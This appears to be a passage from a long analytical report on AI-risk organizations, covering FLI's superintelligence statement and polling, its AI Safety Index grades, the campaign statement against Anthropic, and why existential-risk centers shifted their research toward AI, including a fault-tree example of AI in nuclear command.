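| Who would act | Companies, or governments if companies did not | Not specified |

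The 2023 and 2025 proposals differ mainly in what happens if nobody can agree. Companies could have resumed training after six months under the 2023 proposal, even if the safety experts were still arguing. The 2025 proposal would keep the ban until those who wanted to build superintelligence had convinced both scientists and the public.

The statement allows companies to keep existing chatbots and build somewhat better ones. This makes it easier for people who like current AI to support the statement, but harder for legislators to turn it into law. FLI describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all mental tasks. A regulator would need a limit that applies before a company reaches that point, for example on computing power or on how much research AI systems may do without supervision, and the signatories would probably disagree about where to set it. The word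 "broad" would also be hard to define in law, because the statement doesn't specify how many dissenters a consensus can include, on either side. LeCun, for example, has dismissed the danger for years.

FLI gathered a wider range of supporters than in 2023. FLI's *Media room* lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, together with the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the businessman Richard Branson and five Nobel laureates. No head of a leading AI company signed, and neither did Musk, who had signed in 2023.

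FLI released with the statement a poll of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought people should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation, and 73% wanted strong regulation. In a random sample of this size, chance would rarely move such figures by more than two or three percentage points.

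The wording matters more, because the 64% combines people who want superhuman AI never to exist with people who would accept it once it was safe, and hardly anyone would say they prefer an uncontrollable machine. FLI also paid for the survey. The results are decent evidence that few Americans want companies to proceed without rules, but they don't show that voters would support a particular ban if they heard that it might raise prices or that China might not follow it.

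### The AI Safety Index

Since December 2024 FLI has also published the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. By 2026 the grades covered six domains, which NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

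FLI's staff collect public documents and test results and send each company a survey. The experts read this material and grade each company from A to F in each domain. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F, and averages them. A dash in the table marks a gap.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
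| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | — |
| DeepSeek | Not included | F | D | F |
| Alibaba | Not included | Not included | D- | — |
| Mistral | Not included | Not included | Not included | F |

The 2026 grades come from a South Korean newspaper report by 민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*. According to the report, FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned limits at which they had said they would stop development. FLI feared that each retreat would pressure the other companies to lower their standards. Russell also said companies were backing away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

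An average grade can hide a low grade in existential safety, the domain that matters most to someone worried about extinction. A company with a B in five domains and an F in existential safety would average (5 × 3 + 0)/6 = 2.5, roughly a C+. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic got the best overall grade although the report described all nine companies' efforts on existential safety as "entirely inadequate".

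A company can also earn a good overall grade while raising serious concerns in one area. According to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Anthropic led five of the six domains, but the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that a human had kept the final decision.

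#### Objections to the method

Mistral, which came last in 2026, told the news agency AFP that the index was unsuited to the way it develops AI. Mistral publishes its models so that anyone can download and change them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block a user, but Mistral can't do either once someone has a copy. This is a fair reason to judge the two kinds of company by different measures, but the inability to recall an open model is itself one of its risks.

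NDTV reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer FLI's survey. Their grades therefore reflect how much they disclosed as well as how they behaved. A company that keeps careful internal tests secret could get the same grade as one that does no tests. FLI can rightly reply that the public has no reason to trust tests it can't see.

Changes over time are harder to interpret than the rankings within one edition, because FLI has revised the indicators and the panel has changed. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect worse practices, stricter graders or different indicators.

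FLI also chooses the experts who grade the companies it campaigns against. The grades don't obviously favor companies with ties to FLI, since xAI got an F although Musk had paid for FLI's first research grants. But Anthropic has come first in every edition, and Jaan Tallinn, an FLI board member, was an early investor in it. Outside graders are a reasonable protection against such conflicts, but they would be a stronger one if an organization with no position on superintelligence chose them.

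Despite these faults, the index names companies, describes what they have done and comes out regularly, so a journalist can ask a company why it got an F in a particular domain.

### The "pro-human" movement

FLI's campaigns in 2026 focused less on superintelligence and more on things people had already experienced. In February it announced Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation, according to FLI's *Our content*. The campaign began with advertisements across the United States.

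In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on AI companions, programs that imitate a friend or partner. The plan included training for crisis counselors and a form for residents to report harm. Such reports could show which products cause harm and how, but not how common the harm is, because people who have had no problems don't file reports and publicity increases the number of people who file them.

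That month FLI also announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles that conservative, progressive and civil-society groups had agreed on. FLI presented the declaration as a way to define the movement's goals. Later that year, it brought supporters together in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly.

The campaigns partly address researchers' 2023 accusation that FLI was ignoring present harms. A parent can worry about a teenager's AI companion without believing that machines might exterminate humanity. The two concerns can lead to the same law, such as one requiring independent tests before release, but a law can also address only one of them. If a state banned AI companions for children but let companies train any model they liked, the parents would get what they wanted and the danger of superintelligence would be unchanged.

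#### What FLI claimed about the midterm elections

Two days after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Kleinman said that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said that voters in Republican and Democratic states had supported candidates who ran on regulating AI, and had punished those who took money from Silicon Valley.

He named no candidate, race or survey of voters, so the claim cannot be checked from his statement. Even a list of winners would not be enough, because if seven in ten candidates in both parties had promised to regulate AI, about seven in ten winners would have done so too, even if no voter cared. A fair test would be to compare similar races in which the candidates disagreed about AI, or to ask voters what decided their vote. FLI's own poll makes it plausible that regulation was popular, but people can favor a policy and still vote on other issues, such as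 prices or immigration.

### The statement against Anthropic

Just before Anthropic's stock market debut, the signatories of the November 2026 statement accused the company of using a reputation for safety to gain money and power. The Center for AI Safety almost certainly organized the statement. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* names the center as the publisher, and the contact addresses on the website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* belong to the center. The center's own press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it had "joined" a coalition in signing.

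FLI took part as a supporter. Tegmark, Aguirre and Van Beek signed, as did Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The other signatories included both Émile Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Verdon and Tegmark want opposite policies but can agree that a company's image is misleading. The wide support depended on asking for very little, as it had with FLI's 2015 letter.

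One of the signatories' three main charges was that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". In 2023 it had promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required safeguards, which could have meant pausing while competitors continued. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment to pause. No one disputes the change, but "quietly" is a poor description, since Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended it to *Time*. He said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

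Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having fully kept that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The main list of revisions on Anthropic's website did not highlight the change to this commitment, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

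The charge of self-serving lobbying is more debatable. The Center for AI Safety alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York. In autumn 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked, and critics objected that it would override important state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal government work, answered that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the text (thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Replying to similar criticism in October, Amodei cited costly decisions as evidence against it, including support for a California safety law, the delayed release of a powerful model and a dispute with the Department of Defense (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

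The third charge was that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI systems while warning about them. Before selling its shares, the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model, Claude, helps build the next. Tegmark contrasted the company's public warnings with this promise of a competitive advantage.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. On the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, but he did not mention the statement. He compared Anthropic to a driver who used to go 60 miles per hour, could now go 200, and might choose 90 while working out how to go faster safely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Supporters can point out that 90 is less than half the possible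 speed, though critics can reply that it is still 50 percent faster than before.

The underlying disagreement is about whether a comparatively careful company at the front makes the race safer. Anthropic's withdrawal might leave the decision to less careful people if others would build superintelligence anyway, but it might slow everyone down if the company's presence attracts talent, money and political trust to the race. The statement doesn't provide evidence for either view. It also didn't discourage investors much, since Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, up from about $1.5 trillion at the price it had sold the shares for.

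### Whether campaigning helps

FLI's conferences, research grants and Asilomar principles had not stopped AI companies from racing, and in 2026 several companies weakened their self-imposed limits. Tegmark concluded that voluntary promises were not enough. If he is right, somebody has to persuade legislators to pass binding rules, and legislators respond to voters as well as to experts. FLI is better placed to campaign for such rules than most of the centers because it can risk angering AI companies.

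It is hard to measure how much campaigning has damaged FLI's credibility. Readers know that a campaigner has reasons to choose the most alarming true facts. FLI also exaggerated about the elections and about its own size and age in ways that would embarrass a research institute, which makes its better-supported work, such as the index, easier to dismiss. A false name on a petition or a careless grant offer has the same effect.

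Campaigning also gives opponents a political argument. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary published on the day of Anthropic's debut, accuses FLI and its allies of wanting a "centralized authority" to control AI. The wording is partisan, but Buterin has a related worry. Enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence would require governments to monitor chip factories and data centers, and FLI's short statements don't specify who would oversee those governments.

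People concerned about present harms still think that warnings about extinction help the industry. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this criticism of AI companies in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). She said that talk of existential risk took attention away from military systems that already kill people. The criticism applies less to FLI, which has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015 and now spends heavily on issues such as AI companions.

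FLI still seems to have access to governments. In September 2026 it cosponsored a forum in New York on a treaty for autonomous weapons with six governments, the Red Cross and the UN's human rights office, and it was already working with Florida. Its access to companies seems to have weakened. In 2015 two founders of DeepMind came to FLI's private conference in Puerto Rico. Amodei seems very unlikely to accept such an invitation from people who have just told investors not to buy his company's shares.

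That loss matters only if private conversations with the companies would have achieved more than public pressure, and neither has yet stopped anyone from trying to build superintelligence. Other organizations can also specialize in working with companies privately. The Centre for the Governance of AI advises companies on their safety policies, and its advice may carry more weight when another group is publicly demanding a ban. The risk is that officials and executives will treat every researcher who warns about extinction as part of FLI's campaign.

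## The move from many risks toward AI

Student fellowships at Cambridge and Chicago have dropped most of their subjects other than AI, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) now calls itself an AI think tank. But broad-mandate centers have not all moved the same way, as their own lists of publications and projects show.

### Counting papers and projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Publications* lists the institute's academic articles from 2013 to 2024. In this table, an article counts as about AI if its title mentions AI, superintelligence, language models or robots.

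| Years | Academic articles | About AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| 2017–2019 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 2020–2021 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| 2022–2024 | 12 | 3 | 25% |

GCRI therefore moved to AI and then largely moved away again. Titles are a rough guide, since a 2013 article on treaties for emerging technologies may well discuss AI, but the rise and fall are too large for a few such cases to explain. Baum's own website lists 15 items from 2025 and 2026 under recent work. Three are about AI, seven about democracy and catastrophic risk, three about war, one about militaries and one about outer space. Many are commentaries, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier articles.

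In 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 33 projects. Judging by their descriptions, 24 are about AI and two are about AI combined with nuclear or other dangers. The other seven are general, such as a podcast and a letter to world leaders on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. No project deals with nuclear weapons or biotechnology alone, although the menu above Kleinman's November 2026 statement still lists both as focus areas. FLI's shift toward AI was smaller than these figures suggest, because its first grant competition, in 2015, was about AI and its nuclear projects were already small in 2018.

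The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) seems to have changed least. In a report on the months after September 2019, CSER named four research areas: biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks. AI is also not its present director's main subject. These facts are weaker evidence than a count of papers, because a program's name may not match what its researchers publish. For example, AI:FAR, a Cambridge program on AI, includes an article on the lessons of COVID-19 in its list *Academic papers*.

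The wider literature also still covers many risks. Jehn and colleagues searched a database in July 2024 for documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, and grouped them by how many references they shared. The number of documents per year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest topic, with climate change a close second, but each topic's share had stayed fairly similar since 2010. The search misses AI safety papers that don't use either term, so it probably understates the growth of AI research.

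The shift is much clearer in money and jobs. FLI spent more than 130 times as much in 2025 as GCRI's entire budget in 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and studies only AI, had 40 staff at the end of 2025. The field can move toward AI even if nobody changes subject. For example, if an AI organization grows from ten people to 40 while a broad one shrinks from ten to one, the share of people working on AI rises from half to 98%.

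### Four possible causes

The centers may have shifted toward AI because researchers came to think it more dangerous, because it advanced faster than they expected, because funders preferred to support work on it, or because governments and the press asked for advice about it. These causes overlap, since a better AI system can raise risk estimates, attract donors and alarm governments at the same time. The order of events helps to separate them in some cases.

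Higher estimates of AI risk don't explain GCRI's turn to AI well. Its AI share was highest in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and fell as language models improved. Baum concludes in his analysis that an imminent takeover by such models is unlikely, though he describes the remaining uncertainty as worrying. In April 2025 he gave as one reason for skepticism the theory that language models are "bags of heuristics", meaning large collections of rules of thumb. At FHI, high estimates of AI risk accompanied the turn to AI and probably contributed to it, but the best-known estimate, Ord's one in ten, appeared years after FHI had reorganized.

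Faster AI progress fits FLI's recent campaigns better as an explanation. In June 2026, after Anthropic warned about AI systems that improve themselves, FLI responded that "we are approaching a runaway to superintelligence". Faster progress also fits the student programs, which narrowed their focus after ChatGPT's release. Even Baum wrote about recent AI cybersecurity incidents in July 2026, although he remained doubtful about AI takeover.

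The best evidence about funders comes from GCRI. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists its larger grants, which total about $360,000 for 2011 to 2016. The US Department of Homeland Security gave just over half of this, mostly for studies of dangerous emerging technologies. Only one grant, $100,000 from FLI's 2015 competition, was for work on AI. The grants listed for 2017 to 2022 total about $1.4 million, and 70% of that went to projects with AI in their titles, all funded by Gordon Irlam's foundation. The only later grant listed is $53,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2024, and the list gives no subject for it.

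GCRI's AI papers began to appear after its first AI grant and became rare once Irlam's grants stopped. This suggests that funding determined how much AI research GCRI could do, but not that it created the interest in AI, since Baum had published a survey of experts on human-level AI in 2011, before any of these grants. Staff who wrote about AI also left in 2021 and 2022, which would have reduced the number of AI papers even if the funding had continued.

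Governments created some of the demand directly. At least four of FLI's 33 projects respond to official processes: President Trump's AI Action Plan, the European AI Act, the international AI safety summits and the United Nations' work on AI. Governments have also asked about other risks. The law that the US Congress passed in 2022 required an assessment of several kinds of global catastrophe.

It is harder to show that press attention changed anyone's research, but researchers do follow events. Jehn and colleagues found that the number of new documents about pandemics rose in 2020, while the number on every other topic fell or stayed level. They suggest that people who normally studied other risks had turned to COVID-19. ChatGPT could have had a similar effect on students and donors, and it has held their attention longer than the pandemic did.

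### The case for concentrating on AI

Ord estimates that AI is three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe this century, and a hundred times as likely as nuclear war. These estimates don't imply that all the money should go to AI, because the cheapest and most useful research on any subject tends to get funded first.

If doubling the spending on any risk removes 1% of that risk, doubling AI spending would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, and doubling pandemic spending would lower it by about 0.03. The next dollar would then do more good on AI until AI spending was three times as large as pandemic spending. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for AI risks and $99 million for biosecurity, a ratio of about two to one. On these assumptions, it should have given AI a larger share.

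The result depends on the estimate for AI, which is one of the least certain. If the risk from AI is one in a hundred and the pandemic figure stays the same, the balance reverses, and pandemic spending should be more than three times AI spending. The result also assumes that money is equally effective at reducing both risks, which is doubtful. Researchers know how to test a vaccine, but nobody has yet shown how to test whether a superintelligence would be safe.

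Supporters of concentration also think AI is the nearest danger. If superintelligence might arrive within ten years, research done afterward could be useless, whereas people will still need to prevent nuclear war in the 2040s. But putting off work on nuclear war is also risky. At the median rate in GCRI's 2013 model, about 0.9% a year, the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war during a ten-year delay is almost 9%. Few people expect such a war to kill everyone, so someone who cares only about extinction may accept that risk.

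AI may also change the other risks. FLI has a project on "AI convergence", its term for the way AI can amplify the dangers of other technologies that have both peaceful and harmful uses. It advises American policymakers on how AI affects biological, nuclear and cyber threats. This is a good reason for every center to learn about AI but a weaker reason to study AI alone, because someone has to know how nuclear forces or virus laboratories work to judge what AI would change.

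### The case against it

AI research is much more crowded than it was when FHI and GCRI took it up. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, and AI companies and governments now employ many specialists. A broad center that publishes a paper on AI policy competes with all of them, but it would face far less competition if it studied volcanoes near undersea cables or how to feed people after a global harvest failure.

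Food research is also the clearest example of a subject that grew out of the study of existential risk. Jehn and colleagues found that most fields mention these risks only as a point of discussion, but that the founding texts directly inspired the literature on food security and resilience. This literature has formed a distinct group of publications since 2015. If the early centers had focused on AI from the start, this research might have begun later or not at all.

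Nuclear war, by contrast, did not form a group of its own in their analysis, even though researchers have studied it for about as long as climate change. This suggests that research on existential risk and research on nuclear weapons are not closely connected, a problem that broad centers could help to solve. It doesn't prove that nuclear war is neglected, because nuclear specialists have their own journals and seldom need the phrase "global catastrophic risk".

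If every center studied only AI, comparing risks would also become harder, and nobody would be responsible for noticing that another danger had become more urgent. In its 2024 report, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued that the world needs an independent institute "to assess the size and urgency of the various risks". AI specialists can't easily do this, because they know most about one risk and their jobs depend on its importance.

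Researchers can also apply what they know about one risk to another. One study summarized on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* draws lessons for AI from biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Baum's recent advice on campaigning relies partly on climate policy. He argues that climate advocates failed in the 2010s while they worked mainly with insiders, and succeeded after they involved ordinary citizens. He sees a similar opportunity in public opposition to AI data centers. The comparison may not hold, since people can't see a dangerous capability in a model the way they can see a data center in their town.

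### AI in nuclear command

A broad mandate is most useful for studying risks that interact, such as AI and nuclear weapons. In the military AI chapter of its latest annual report, the Global Challenges Foundation argues that AI lets armed forces act faster, which pushes their rivals to do the same and leaves less time for human judgment. Commanders may also accept a machine's recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. The foundation describes the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk.

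GCRI's fault tree for false alarms shows how this could happen. In the earlier invented example, each of two countries has 100 alarms a year. Two successive assessments each let through one alarm in 50, and leaders launch in response to one in ten of the alarms that pass both. The yearly chance of war is then about 0.8%.

Now suppose that an AI system halves the errors in the first assessment, so that only one alarm in 100 gets through. If the officers who make the second assessment trust the system and pass on one alarm in ten instead of one in 50, leaders in each country face an apparent attack 100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.1 times a year, up from 0.04. The yearly chance of war rises to about 2%, even though the system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. If leaders also have less time to decide and launch in one case out of five, the chance rises to about 4%.

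An AI specialist who tested only the system's accuracy would call it an improvement. A nuclear specialist would know that the second assessment is supposed to be independent, but might not know how readily people defer to an automated recommendation. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke at CSER had already described six ways that AI in or around nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

The Federation of American Scientists, an American policy organization, now does related work through its Global Risk Program, which covers nuclear war, pandemics, biological attacks and collisions with objects from space. Its *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) examines what happens when people introduce AI into these and other dangerous fields, and has produced a memo on nuclear command. The project's main report, *Converging Risks*, discusses military decision support, cyber operations and biological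 design together as high-risk uses of AI. It recommends that government agencies learn to check claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. The same technical staff could then serve several agencies, a practical benefit of studying the risks together.

Some critics think this research exaggerates the danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* links the fear to decades of films and television, and notes that funders have spent millions of dollars on the subject. The spending is a fair objection to calling the subject neglected. The criticism is weaker against the fault tree, in which humans still decide whether to launch and the AI changes only the information and time they have.

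### Broad work that has shrunk and broad work that continues

GCRI is the clearest case of a center whose broad work shrank as its income fell. The grants it lists from the Survival and Flourishing Fund dropped from $257,000 in 2021 to $53,000 in 2024, and its staff shrank from five to one. The closures at Oxford are not good evidence of a shortage of money, because FHI still had a large grant to spend and the Global Priorities Institute did not explain its closure.

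Some broad work has continued with modest support. The Global Challenges Foundation still publishes its yearly report. Baum, working alone at GCRI, organized a symposium on world peace in March 2026. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money, made grants in 2025 for research on how to end a nuclear war and for journalism about AI.

Other nuclear work has attracted funding by including AI. FLI funded the workshop that led to a March 2026 report on AI and nuclear risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Biological research can also attract AI funding, because a language model might help someone make a pathogen. Volcanoes and emergency food have no obvious connection to AI, so research on them depends on the few donors who care about those subjects for their own sake.
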